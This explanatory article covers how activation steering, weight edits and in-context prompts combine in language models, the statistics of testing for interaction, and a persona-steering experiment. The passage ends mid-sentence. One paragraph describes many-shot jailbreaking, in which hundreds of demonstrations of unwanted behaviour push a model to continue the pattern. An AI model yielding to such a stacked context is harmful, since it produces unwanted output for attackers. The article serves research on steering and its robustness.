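# How activation steering and model edits hold up when combined with prompts and long contexts

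## What steering, model edits and prompts each change in a model

A language model's answer depends on its weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and on its context, which is the text it receives before it answers. Developers can change the model's behaviour internally by adding a vector to its hidden states while it runs, which is activation steering, or by rewriting some of its weights, which is a model edit. They can also change the context without changing the model. A steered or edited model still receives prompts, so both kinds of change can affect its answers.

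Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested steering combined with in-context examples in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, whether it would say certain statements, which fitted personas such as psychopathy or narcissism. Without examples, the model rarely gave the persona's answer. The researchers then put up to 128 question-and-answer pairs before the question, all answered as the persona would. The model mostly gave its usual answers when there were few examples, but switched rather suddenly to the persona's answers as more were added. When the researchers steered against the persona, it took more examples to cause the switch. But with the longest contexts, the model gave the persona's answer nearly every time, whatever the steering strength.

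When steering seems to stop working in a long context, the context may have disabled it, or the steering may be as strong as before but outweighed by a stronger influence. The final answers look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of what each intervention changes in the model.

### Inside the model

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as a pair of additions. An attention block gathers information from other tokens and adds its result to the token's vector, and a feed-forward block, a small network that works on one token at a time, adds another:

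state after the layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call its value at a given token and layer a hidden state or activation. Every block takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back, so a researcher who adds a vector to the stream is changing it the same way the model's own blocks do.

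Attention carries information between positions. For each token, an attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. An instruction at the top of a conversation can influence an answer at the bottom only through attention.

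The keys and values of past tokens stay fixed as the text grows, so the model stores them in an attention cache, or KV cache, instead of computing them again. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) divides the cache's use into two phases. First, a "prefill" pass fills the cache from the prompt. Then each new token adds its own key and value and attends to everything stored. Operators can also compute the entries for a standing prompt once and reuse them across queries, as *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) points out.

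After the last layer, a final matrix converts the last token's state into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If Yes and No are the only options, the probability of Yes is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the score for Yes minus the score for No. Raising g from 0 to 3 increases the probability of Yes from 50% to 95%, but raising it from 3 to 6 only increases the probability to 99.8%.

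### Activation steering

Bigelow and colleagues steered with contrastive activation addition, a method that Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, had introduced. It starts from multiple-choice questions with two options, one showing a behaviour (sycophancy, say, which is telling users what they want to hear) and one showing its opposite. The researchers ran each question through the model twice, once ending in each answer letter, and recorded the residual stream at that letter. Then they averaged and subtracted:

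d = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation without it

The two prompts in a pair differ only in the final letter, so most of what the question itself contributes cancels out. When the model later answers a new question, the researchers add the vector to the hidden state h at one chosen layer, for every token after the user's prompt:

h′ = h + m·d

The number m is the steering magnitude. A negative m pushes against the behaviour.

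In a toy model, each hidden state holds two numbers. Prompts with the behaviour produce (3, 1) and (5, 1), with mean (4, 1). Prompts without it produce (1, 2) and (3, 2), with mean (2, 2). The difference between the means is d = (2, −1). A new question produces h = (1, 2). Steering adds m times d, so the state becomes (3, 1) with m = +1 and (−1, 3) with m = −1. For simplicity, the first number is also the score for Yes, the answer that shows the behaviour, and the second is the score for No. Without steering, the Yes score minus the No score is −1, which makes Yes 27% likely. Positive steering raises this gap to 2 and the probability to 88%, while negative steering lowers them to −4 and 2%. Each unit of m shifts the gap by 3, but the probability rises by 61 points and falls by only 25, because it starts at 27% and can't go below zero.

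In a real model, researchers add the steering vector at an intermediate layer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and got the largest effects around layer 13. When asked whether people should eat only dessert, the model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector at a multiplier of m = 2 and recommended a balanced diet at m = −2. Larger multipliers made the text worse, so the researchers kept to a narrow range. Multipliers are not comparable across papers, because some researchers multiply the raw difference of means and others first rescale it to length one. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) scales the vector in proportion to the length of the current hidden state, so the same setting adds a longer vector to a longer state.

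The vector also affects the layers above the steered one, which compute their keys and values from the altered state. These keys and values are cached, and later tokens attend to them. Belitsky and colleagues argue that small changes can compound in this way across layers and tokens until the text deteriorates. Their alternative changes the cached keys and values once, at one prompt token, before the answer begins.

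When researchers steer only the tokens after the prompt, the unsteered model has already filled the cache for the whole prompt, including any examples in it. The vector acts only on the later tokens that attend to that cache, and its effect is not guaranteed to be equally strong in every case. Lu and colleagues note that a fixed vector's effect on the output depends on the hidden state it is added to and on the computation that follows, and a long context changes both.

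### Model edits

A model edit changes the weights and lasts until someone changes them again. The edited model processes every token, including those in the context, so it also computes the key-value cache.

The targeted weight edit aims at a single fact. Researchers write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and try to replace the object. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, moved the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris in this manner. They had traced factual recall largely to feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, and they treated one weight matrix W in such a block as a lookup table. A vector for the subject (the key k*, unrelated to attention keys) goes in, and a vector carrying what the model has stored about the subject comes out. They searched for an output v* that would make the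 model answer "Paris", and then solved for a new matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, chosen so that Ŵk* = v*

Here C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, which lets the formula change other entries as little as possible. Λ is proportional to the error that the edit must correct. On a standard test, the edited GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

Context matters here too, because the subject's key varies with the words before it. To account for this, Meng and colleagues averaged the key over 50 random openings of two to ten tokens, but that gives little reason to expect the edit to hold after a chat history of several thousand tokens.

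Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, list the three aims by which the field judges an edit, which are efficacy (the model gives the new answer), locality (unrelated knowledge survives) and generalization (the model applies the new fact in tasks the edit never covered). They tested MEMIT, a later method of the same family, by asking edited models about the same subject but a different relation, with a question like "Who designed the Space Needle?" The models still answered with the edit's new object in 70 to 75% of cases, depending on the model. When the subject was different and the relation the same, they did so in about 20% of cases. The edit was tied more to the subject's name than to the fact. Ye and colleagues also found that the verdict on an edit can depend on the test format alone, because edits that look rigid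 when a model must complete a bare sentence can carry over well to complex questions when a recent chat model answers in ordinary conversation.

Fine-tuning on synthetic documents is a broader approach that trains the model on many invented texts that treat a false fact as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) began with a detailed description of a world in which, for example, bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model used the description to write news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents, and then revised them. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document, because models trained without these measures brought up the fact in unrelated answers. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture with LoRA, which trains a small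 set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Facts implanted this way generally survived challenges in the context much better than targeted edits did, except where they contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

### What the context can do

A system prompt is instructions that the operator places before the conversation. The operator can use it to request a tone or role, or to assert a fact. To compare prompting with their weight changes, Slocum and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude write 20 system prompts for each false fact and kept the most convincing.

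In-context examples show the model what to do instead of telling it. Panickssery and colleagues left them out of their main comparison because a few examples worked less well than a system prompt in early trials on Llama 2. The persona experiment, which used up to 128 examples, got a different result, so a finding about "prompting" should state the number of examples, N.

Long conversations and documents may contain arguments against an edited fact or material irrelevant to the question. In a conversation, the context also includes the model's own earlier replies. The model stores all of this in the same form, as entries in the attention cache.

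Long contexts also made many-shot jailbreaking possible. In this attack, the attacker fills the context with demonstrations of unwanted behaviour, sometimes hundreds, so that the model continues the pattern. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) showed that the attack worked on the most widely used commercial models of the time and became predictably more effective with more demonstrations.

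### How AxBench scores steering

Yes-or-no questions allow researchers to read the effect straight off the probabilities. Free text needs a judge. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a widely used benchmark for it. A method must work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the model's answers to ordinary instructions, and a second language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three counts:

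- the concept score, for how well the answer incorporates the concept
- the instruct score, for how well it relates to the instruction
- the fluency score

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c), which also runs from 0 to 2. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, where an ordinary average would give 1.67. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so a method gains nothing by mentioning the bridge if it ignores the question. For each concept, the researchers draw ten instructions, use half to pick the best steering strength and report the score on the other half.

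Prompting beat every internal method in the original tests. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, later narrowed the gap with a better way of training the vectors. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, again found prompting ahead overall. Their benchmark combines the same three ratings but runs from 0 to 4, so its scores can't be compared directly with AxBench's. These rankings compare steering and prompting as alternatives. A steering strength that works best on isolated instructions may be too weak or too strong once a system prompt or a long history is present.

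### Persisting and adding

An internal edit persists in a given context if it still has any effect there. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests persistence by putting a competing role in the system prompt and checking whether steering remains effective. The effects of the edit and the context are additive if the edit's effect is the same size with the context as without it, which is a stricter condition than persistence.

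The toy model shows how much the result depends on whether the effects of steering and examples add. Steering at m = −1 lowered the model's score gap from −1 to −4. If a set of examples raises the gap by 4, the gap without steering is now 3, and the model says Yes 95% of the time. If the two effects add, steering lowers the gap to 0 and the probability of Yes to 50%. If steering lowers the gap by only 1 in this context, to 2, it still has an effect, but the two effects no longer add, and the probability of Yes is 88%. Steering might also do nothing or raise the gap.

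The measured effect of steering also depends on the scale. In the additive case, steering lowers the gap g by 3 points with or without the examples, but it lowers the probability by 45 percentage points with them and 25 without them. Someone comparing percentages would conclude that the examples had made steering stronger. Researchers therefore often compare effects in log-odds, which in this two-answer case equal the gap g.

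Even when the effects of steering and examples add together, steering may not change the answer. If further examples raise the toy model's gap by another 6 points, steering still lowers it by the full 3, but the model still answers Yes 99.8% of the time. The near-uniform answers at the end of the persona experiment could likewise have occurred with steering at full effect.

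## How to test whether two interventions add up

To find out whether steering keeps its full effect in a long context, researchers have to measure that effect with and without the context. This takes four conditions: neither intervention, steering alone, the long context alone, and both. Statisticians call this a two-by-two factorial experiment. Steering and the context are its factors, each factor has two levels (absent or present), and each of the four combinations is a cell.

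Suppose a model answers Yes to a question with these probabilities:

| | No examples | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Steering | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Steering raises the probability of Yes by 0.22 without the examples and by 0.46 with them. The average of these two figures, 0.34, is the main effect of steering. The interaction is the amount by which the context's effect changes when the edit is present:

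interaction = (both − edit only) − (context only − neither)

Here the interaction is (0.73 − 0.27) − (0.27 − 0.05) = 0.24. Rearranging the four terms gives (both − context only) − (edit only − neither), which is how much the edit's effect changes when the context is present. So saying that the examples strengthen steering is equivalent to saying that steering strengthens the examples.

Researchers often get the interaction from a regression. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, set out the usual version for yes-or-no outcomes, which here would be:

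log-odds of Yes = b₀ + b₁·edit + b₂·context + b₃·edit·context

The edit and the context each take the value 0 or 1, and b₃ is the interaction in log-odds. In this equation, b₁ is the edit's effect when the context is absent, though papers often call it the edit's main effect. It equals the edit's average effect only if b₃ is zero.

A researcher can run the same question through a language model in all four cells (neither intervention, each one alone, and both) and compute an interaction for each question. Epidemiologists can't do this with smoking because each person either smoked or did not, so they must worry that smokers differ from non-smokers in other ways.

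### The same cells on two scales

The steering and the examples in the table do not interact at all in log-odds. The model starts at −3, and each intervention adds 2, so the four cells are −3, −1, −1 and +1. If the same two interventions act on questions with other starting points, the probabilities change as follows:

| Baseline log-odds | Neither | Steering only | Examples only | Both | Interaction in probability | Interaction in log-odds |
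|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 | +0.24 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.18 | 0 |

When effects are measured in probability, steering and examples seem to reinforce each other in the top row and interfere with each other in the bottom row, although the two rows differ only in their baseline.

This happens with real data too. VanderWeele and Knol use a study of lung cancer in which the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. In percentage points the interaction is positive, because the risk with both was 2.99 points higher than adding the separate increases would predict. In ratios it is negative. Smoking alone multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, which predicts a 53-fold increase with both, but the actual increase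 was 41-fold. They note that if both factors have any effect, there is always an interaction on some scale. Readers therefore learn little from a report that steering and prompting "interact" unless it gives the scale.

The right scale depends on what the researcher wants to know. VanderWeele and Knol favour differences in probability for public health decisions, because these translate directly into numbers of people. By the same reasoning, an operator who wants to know how many more harmful answers will reach users should use the probability scale.

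Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered a different case, in which psychologists measure how often people recall something to learn about memory. Nobody knows exactly how the quality of a memory translates into a probability of recall. Loftus imagined an experiment in which recall fell further in one condition than in another between 5 and 20 seconds, and drew four plausible curves linking memory quality to recall, all compatible with the data. Under two of the curves, people in the first condition also lost more information. Under the third, both groups lost the same amount, and under the fourth, people in the first condition lost less.

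In a language model, the softmax function fixes how the gap between two answers' scores translates into probability. For a question with two possible answers, researchers can measure this gap directly, and it equals the log-odds. That is a good reason to prefer log-odds when testing whether a context weakens steering. The interventions may still operate on a different scale, because the layers after the steered one can change the effect nonlinearly before it reaches the scores.

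For the same reason, an interaction is weak evidence about mechanism. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease that needs two independent stages, each with a 1% chance. One exposure doubles the chance of one stage, and another raises the chance of the other stage to 5%. Neither exposure affects the other's stage. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% with the first, 0.05% with the second and 0.10% with both, which is a positive interaction if we compare differences in risk but no interaction if we compare ratios. Likewise, an interaction between steering and examples doesn't necessarily mean that the examples interfere with the vector.

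Averaging probabilities across questions before converting them to log-odds can also create an interaction. Suppose one question has baseline log-odds of −3 and another has +1, and steering and examples each add 2 to the log-odds of both questions. The average probabilities are 0.39 with neither intervention, 0.61 with either one alone, and 0.86 with both. Converted to log-odds, these averages are −0.45, 0.45 and 1.83, which gives an interaction of +0.48 that neither question has. It is safer to compute log-odds for each question first and then average them.

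### Interactions that no scale removes

Some interactions survive every change of scale. Suppose researchers steer a model against agreeing with a user's false claim, and measure how often it agrees:

| | Short prompt | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Steering | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Steering lowers agreement from 0.40 to 0.20 on the short prompt and raises it from 0.60 to 0.75 in the conversation. In log-odds, the two effects are −0.98 and +0.69. They have opposite signs on every scale that keeps the probabilities in order, so they can't be equal on any of them. Researchers have found conversations that reverse the effect of steering in this way.

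Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes it disappear, and nonremovable if none does. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, give a medical example of a nonremovable one. Among women of normal weight, those who had used a certain hormone therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of those who had never used it, while among obese women the ratio was 0.67.

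A reversal can be easy to miss because it may affect only one of the two factors. If the probability is 0.10 with neither, 0.70 with steering, 0.40 with examples and 0.60 with both, steering raises the probability in either context. But the examples raise it without steering and lower it with steering, so no scale can make the effects additive. As a quick check, there is a reversal if half the interaction is larger in size than at least one main effect. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, go further and argue that the smallest of the three effects in such a design is always uninterpretable.

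Wagenmakers and colleagues add a borderline category for interactions in which one factor has an effect at only one level of the other. In theory these are nonremovable, since two equal probabilities stay equal on any scale. In practice the claim requires showing that an effect is exactly zero, which a non-significant test does not do. This matters for steering in long contexts because a disabled vector would have zero effect. When the probability of Yes is close to 100%, a few hundred sampled answers would probably not distinguish a disabled vector from one at full strength.

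Such caution is uncommon, at least in psychology. Wagenmakers and colleagues reviewed the 88 articles published in *Psychology and Aging* in 2008, found 66 significant two-by-two interactions, and classified only four as nonremovable. They also gave a questionnaire to 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, and only four recognised a removable interaction as removable.

Berrington de González and Cox warn that counting only reversals would also be a mistake, because it would overlook important removable interactions. For example, if a context cuts the effect of steering from 3 log-odds points to 0.5, the vector still pushes in the right direction, but an operator relying on it would want to know that its effect had shrunk.

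### From four cells to a grid of doses

Steering magnitude and the number of examples both come in doses, and two levels of each can't show where an effect begins or levels off. A grid crosses several magnitudes with several numbers of examples, as Bigelow and colleagues did in their persona experiment. For an invented case, let

log-odds of Yes = −4 + m + log₂(N + 1)

where m is the steering magnitude and N the number of examples. The last term grows by 1 each time N + 1 doubles. The effects are additive, because a unit of steering adds 1 whatever N is. Without steering, the model reaches even odds at 15 examples, so the crossover point N* is 15. It is 31 at m = −1, 7 at m = 1, 3 at m = 2 and 0 at m = 4. A curve through these points is a line of equal effect, since the probability of Yes is 50% everywhere along it.

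Pharmacologists have long used such lines to study pairs of drugs. Under Loewe additivity, which *Additive Dose Response Models* explains, two drugs do not interact if the line of equal effect is straight:

x₁/x₁* + x₂/x₂* = 1

Here x₁* and x₂* are the doses that produce the effect alone, and x₁ and x₂ are the doses that produce it together. The rule suits drugs that can substitute for each other. For the invented grid, the rule predicts that half the steering dose (m = 2) needs half the examples (7.5). It actually needs 3, so an analyst who used Loewe's rule would report synergy between two interventions that are exactly additive in log-odds. *Theory of synergistic effects* argues more generally that straight lines are the exception and that curvature alone does not establish synergy.

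*What is synergy* also presents Bliss independence, an alternative to Loewe's definition. It assumes that the drugs act independently, which gives an expected joint response of y₁ + y₂ − y₁y₂, so two drugs that each work in half of cases should together work in 75%. Researchers who borrow the word "synergy" from pharmacology therefore need to state which definition they use.

A line of equal effect also leaves out a lot of the grid. If the whole right-hand side of the invented formula is multiplied by (1 + m/2), every crossover point for magnitudes above −2 stays where it was, because the log-odds there are zero, but the effects no longer add. With no examples, steering at m = 2 now leaves the log-odds unchanged at −4, while with 15 examples it raises them from 0 to 4. A smooth shift in N* can therefore occur with either additivity or a large interaction, and researchers need data from cells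 away from the crossover to distinguish the two.

A grid with at least three levels of each factor allows a test that requires no choice of scale. Loftus illustrates it with made-up probabilities, which can be relabelled for steering towards a behaviour:

| | Few examples | Some examples | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak steering | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Medium steering | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
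| Strong steering | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The probability rises along every row and down every column, so there is no reversal, but no change of scale can make these effects additive. Strong steering with some examples (0.70) gives a higher probability than medium steering with many (0.65), and medium steering with few examples (0.45) gives a higher probability than weak steering with some (0.35). If the effects were additive on some scale, we could add these two inequalities on that scale, and the terms for "medium steering" and "some examples" would cancel. Strong steering with few examples would then have to give a higher probability than weak steering with many, but it gives a lower one (0.50 versus 0.55). The requirement that the third inequality hold whenever the first two do is called double cancellation. If the top-right cell (weak steering with many examples) were 0.40, the data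 would satisfy this requirement, and a change of scale could remove the interaction.

Tukey's test of additivity asks for less data. It works when there is only one value per cell, for instance when a paper publishes a grid of averages. With a separate term for every cell, the model would fit the grid perfectly and leave nothing from which to estimate the noise. Tukey's solution was to allow a single extra number, k:

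cell = overall mean + row effect + column effect + k × row effect × column effect + noise

If the row effects are −2, 0 and +2, the column effects are −3, 0 and +3, and k is 0.1, then the cell with the highest dose of both interventions is 0.6 above the additive prediction, and the cells that pair the highest dose of one with the lowest dose of the other are 0.6 below it. To estimate k, researchers subtract the additive prediction from each cell, multiply the remainder by that cell's row and column effects, sum over the grid, and divide by the sum of the squared products of those effects. They then use an F-test to check whether k differs from zero. The interaction uses one degree of freedom, so statisticians also call this Tukey's one-degree-of-freedom test.

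Because Tukey's test describes the interaction with a single parameter, k, it can miss interactions that aren't a product of the row and column effects. In *Modification of Tukey's Additivity Test*, Šimeček and Šimečková (2012) simulated grids with 10 rows and either 10 or 50 columns, 10,000 times for each setting. The test did well when the interaction was such a product. When the interaction depended on the row effects but varied across columns independently of the column effects, the test failed to detect it even when it was large. Experiments that cross steering magnitudes with a mixed set of system prompts could easily produce that pattern. The paper's modified test, which estimates the row effects, the column effects and k together, detected this kind of interaction far more often. With many questions per cell, researchers can skip these tests and estimate each cell's departure from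 additivity directly.

Tukey's statistic can also be used to choose a scale. One method listed in *An Analysis of Transformations* (Box and Cox, 1964) is to try several scales and keep the one on which the statistic is smallest. This can make results simpler to describe, but a researcher who picks the scale on which steering and examples look most additive can't then present the additivity as a finding, at least not on the same data.

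### What fractional designs confuse

Each additional two-level factor doubles the number of cells. Crossing steering, examples, a system prompt, a long history and an adversarial request would require 32 cells. A fractional design runs only a chosen subset of them. For example, the trial protocol *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* has five components and uses 16 of the 32 combinations.

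Testing only a fraction of the combinations mixes some effects together, which statisticians call aliasing. In the HIV trial, each main effect is mixed with a four-way interaction, and each two-way interaction with a three-way one. The researchers accepted this because they had no theoretical reason to expect large interactions among three or four components.

A smaller design shows how this can mislead a test of additivity. Steering, examples and a system prompt, each either present or absent, give eight cells. Suppose researchers run only four: none of the three, steering with examples, steering with the system prompt, and examples with the system prompt. They estimate the system prompt's effect by subtracting the average of the two cells without it from the average of the two with it. If the system prompt has no effect but steering and examples have an interaction of +2 in log-odds, the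 interaction raises only the cell with steering and examples, so the estimated effect of the system prompt is −1. The researchers would wrongly conclude that the system prompt suppresses the behaviour, and would miss the interaction they were testing for.

Testing a fraction of the combinations is acceptable here only if two-way interactions can be estimated separately from main effects and from each other. Even then, the estimates depend on three-way interactions being small. Nobody has a good theory of whether a system prompt changes how steering and examples combine, so it is better to test every combination when there is enough compute.

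### Pitfalls with language models

Floor and ceiling effects remain a problem even in log-odds. If a model gives no harmful answers in 100 samples, the true rate could be anything up to about 3%, and a count of zero has no finite log-odds. A rate of 3% is −3.5 in log-odds and a rate of 0.01% is −9.2, so an intervention can shift the log-odds by several points while the count stays at zero. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the probabilities of the answer tokens instead of counting answers, or by choosing questions on which the model's initial rate is near the middle of the range.

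Another common problem is reporting effects only within each group, without a common baseline. In an example from VanderWeele and Knol, asbestos multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 6.1 in non-smokers and 4.7 in smokers. Readers can't tell from these two ratios which group was at greater risk, or whether the interaction in probability was positive. A paper that reports only how much steering changed the answers within each context leaves out the same information. VanderWeele and Knol recommend measuring every cell against one common baseline, and preferably publishing the raw risks. Berrington de González and Cox note that reversals are easier to see when each group has its own baseline. Readers can make both comparisons if the paper reports the four raw values.

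Treating every answer as an independent sample makes results look more certain than they are. Twenty answers to each of 50 questions make 1,000 answers, but answers to the same question resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.5, the 1,000 answers estimate an average rate about as precisely as 95 independent ones. It is better to compute the interaction separately for each question from its four cells, then estimate the uncertainty from the spread of those 50 values. If the questions come from a few templates, the independent units may be the templates rather than the questions.

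Medical trials run in several hospitals have a similar problem, since a treatment may work better in some hospitals than others. Berrington de González and Cox advise looking for features of the hospitals that explain the variation. If there are none, researchers can treat the variation as random, which usually widens the margin of error. With only a few hospitals, they consider the estimate of this variation so fragile that it may be wiser to report each hospital's result separately. The same advice would suit a steering experiment with four system prompts.

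Many studies choose the steering magnitude on short prompts and then use it on long ones. This favours the steering-only condition, because the magnitude was tuned for that condition but not for steering combined with a long context. Steering will then seem to weaken in long contexts even if a different magnitude would have worked just as well there. Tuning and testing on the same questions slightly inflates the steering-only result too, because the chosen magnitude may have scored best partly by chance. Researchers can remove the bias by testing a range of magnitudes in both short and long contexts, on questions not used for tuning.

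When researchers steer against a behaviour, a careless scoring rule counts an answer that has collapsed into repetition as a success, because it does not contain the behaviour. A long context may change how often answers collapse and so create an interaction that has nothing to do with the behaviour. It is better to report three shares for each cell (answers with the behaviour, coherent answers without it, and incoherent answers) than to drop the incoherent answers, because the remaining ones may come from easier questions. For yes-or-no questions, the equivalent check is the total probability of Yes and No. If it is only 5%, the log-odds between them describe very little of what the model would write.

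Finally, adding a large steering vector disturbs the model whatever the vector's direction. Adding a random vector of the same length at the same layer shows how much of the effect comes from that disturbance. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of a behaviour by 3 on short prompts and by 1 in long contexts, while random vectors lower them by 2 and 0. The effect due to the chosen direction is then 1 in both cases, so it does not interact with the context, even though the total effect shrinks in long contexts. The control therefore has to be run in every context, and with several random vectors, since one might happen to point in a relevant direction. The context also needs a control, such as neutral text of the same length, to separate the effect of what the examples contain from the effect of their length.

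### Why a contest between steering and prompting does not answer the question

Benchmarks such as AxBench compare steering alone with prompting alone. These are only two of the four cells, so the comparison can't show whether the effects add up. Suppose a model shows a behaviour 5% of the time with neither intervention, 27% with steering and 50% with a prompt. Prompting has the larger effect, but the rate with both could be 88%, as additivity in log-odds predicts, 50% if steering contributes nothing once the prompt is there, or 30% if the two interfere.

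The overall AxBench score also collapses if steering and a prompt together express the concept strongly but ruin the fluency, even though their effects on the concept may have added perfectly. To measure additivity, a benchmark would have to test the unmodified model, steering alone, the prompt alone, and the two combined, and report the concept, instruction and fluency ratings separately for all four.

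## Steering combined with in-context examples

Bigelow and colleagues (November 2025, revised March 2026) tested every combination of 33 steering magnitudes and 25 numbers of examples, which lets them check whether the two effects add. They propose a formula for all the combinations, in which steering and examples add in log-odds. They derive it from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Examples count as evidence about which persona the model should answer as, and steering changes how likely the persona was before any evidence.

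### The formula and its assumptions

Let c be a target concept, such as a psychopathic persona, and let c′ cover every other way of answering. The researchers call the probability of c, given the context x, the model's belief in c. By Bayes' rule,

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The left side is the log-odds of the belief after the examples. The first term on the right is the prior, the log-odds before any examples. The last term is the evidence, which measures how much better c predicts the examples than c′ does. There are two assumptions here: that two opposed concepts are enough to describe the situation, and that the model gives the persona's answer with a probability equal to its belief in c.

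The researchers modeled the evidence with a rule from research on how people learn concepts, in which each label that conflicts with a concept lowers that concept's log-likelihood by the same amount. All N examples in the persona experiment give the persona's answer, so they all conflict with c′ and none conflicts with c. The evidence for c should therefore grow in proportion to N.

Language models learn from examples more slowly than the counting rule implies. Earlier work on many-shot prompts found that a model's loss on the nth example, which measures how badly it predicts that example's answer, falls towards a floor as a power law, with the part above the floor roughly equal to A/n^α. Adding this part up from the first example to the Nth gives about A/(1−α) × N^(1−α), so the researchers replaced N with γN^(1−α), where γ stands for A/(1−α). With α between 0 and 1, each further example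 still adds evidence, but less than the one before. This discount comes from curves fitted to earlier data and doesn't follow from the counting rule, which weights every example equally.

The steering term depends on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each concept corresponds to a direction in the hidden state, that a hidden state is a weighted sum of such directions, and that the directions of different concepts are nearly perpendicular. If so, a linear classifier with weights w can read the belief off the hidden state v:

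log-odds of c = w·v + constant

Adding m·d to the hidden state adds m(w·d) to the log-odds. The researchers call w·d a and assume that w points along d, which makes a proportional to the squared length of d. In the toy model, d = (2, −1), and subtracting the No score from the Yes score amounts to a classifier with w = (1, −1), so a is 2 + 1 = 3.

In the toy model, the shift is constant even though w and d point in different directions. Additivity instead requires w to stay the same however many examples the context holds.

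Putting the terms together gives

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. The signs in some of the paper's intermediate equations conflict, but in this final form a positive magnitude and a larger number of examples both favour the persona.

Bigelow and colleagues describe a·m as a change to the prior because it does not depend on the context. The model's answers can show whether the shift is constant, but they can't confirm that it is a change to the prior, since steering would produce the same shift if it supplied a fixed amount of extra evidence.

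### How steering moves the crossover point

At the crossover point the log-odds are zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for N gives

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

If a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are m − 4 + √N. Without steering (m = 0), the model reaches even odds when √N = 4, or at 16 examples. It needs 36 examples at m = −2 and only 4 at m = +2. From m = +4 upwards, the persona has at least even odds with no examples, and the formula for N* no longer applies.

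Steering against the persona increases the number of in-context examples needed to bring it out. This number, N*, rises from 16 without steering to 25 at m = −1, 36 at m = −2 and 49 at m = −3. But the steering only delays the switch to the persona. With 128 examples, the probability of the persona's answer is still 98.7% at m = −3, compared with 99.9% without steering.

The formula also explains how sudden the switch looks. In this case, the probability without steering rises from 12% with 4 in-context examples to 88% with 36. The probability follows the usual S-shaped curve when plotted against √N, and steering shifts the curve left or right without changing its shape.

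### The experiment

The questions came from five sets of persona statements on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning. Each set has 1,000 questions, and the persona would answer Yes to half and No to half. The researchers chose personas that models rarely adopt at first but adopt almost completely within 128 examples.

The steering magnitudes ran from −10 to 10, in steps of 0.1 between −1 and 1 and in larger steps outside that range. The number of examples ran from 0 to 128. This gave 825 combinations of magnitude and number of examples for each model and persona. For each combination, the researchers sampled 100 sequences of examples, each followed by a randomly chosen question, and read the probabilities of Yes and No from the model's output instead of counting answers.

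They ran the grid on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and later on Llama-3.1-70B. For the three smaller models, they first looked for the layer where steering worked best, which was layer 12 in Llama, 14 in Qwen and 20 in Gemma. Steering at most other layers had no clear effect.

For each model and persona, they averaged the 100 probabilities in every cell and fitted a, b, γ and α to the averages. They left four of the 33 magnitudes out of the fit, which left 725 averages for four parameters. Many cells with long contexts sit close to 100%, so the researchers gave crowded ranges of N less weight. To test the predictions, they repeatedly held back two or three neighbouring magnitudes, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing cells. These are the correlations between the held-out predictions and the models' behaviour:

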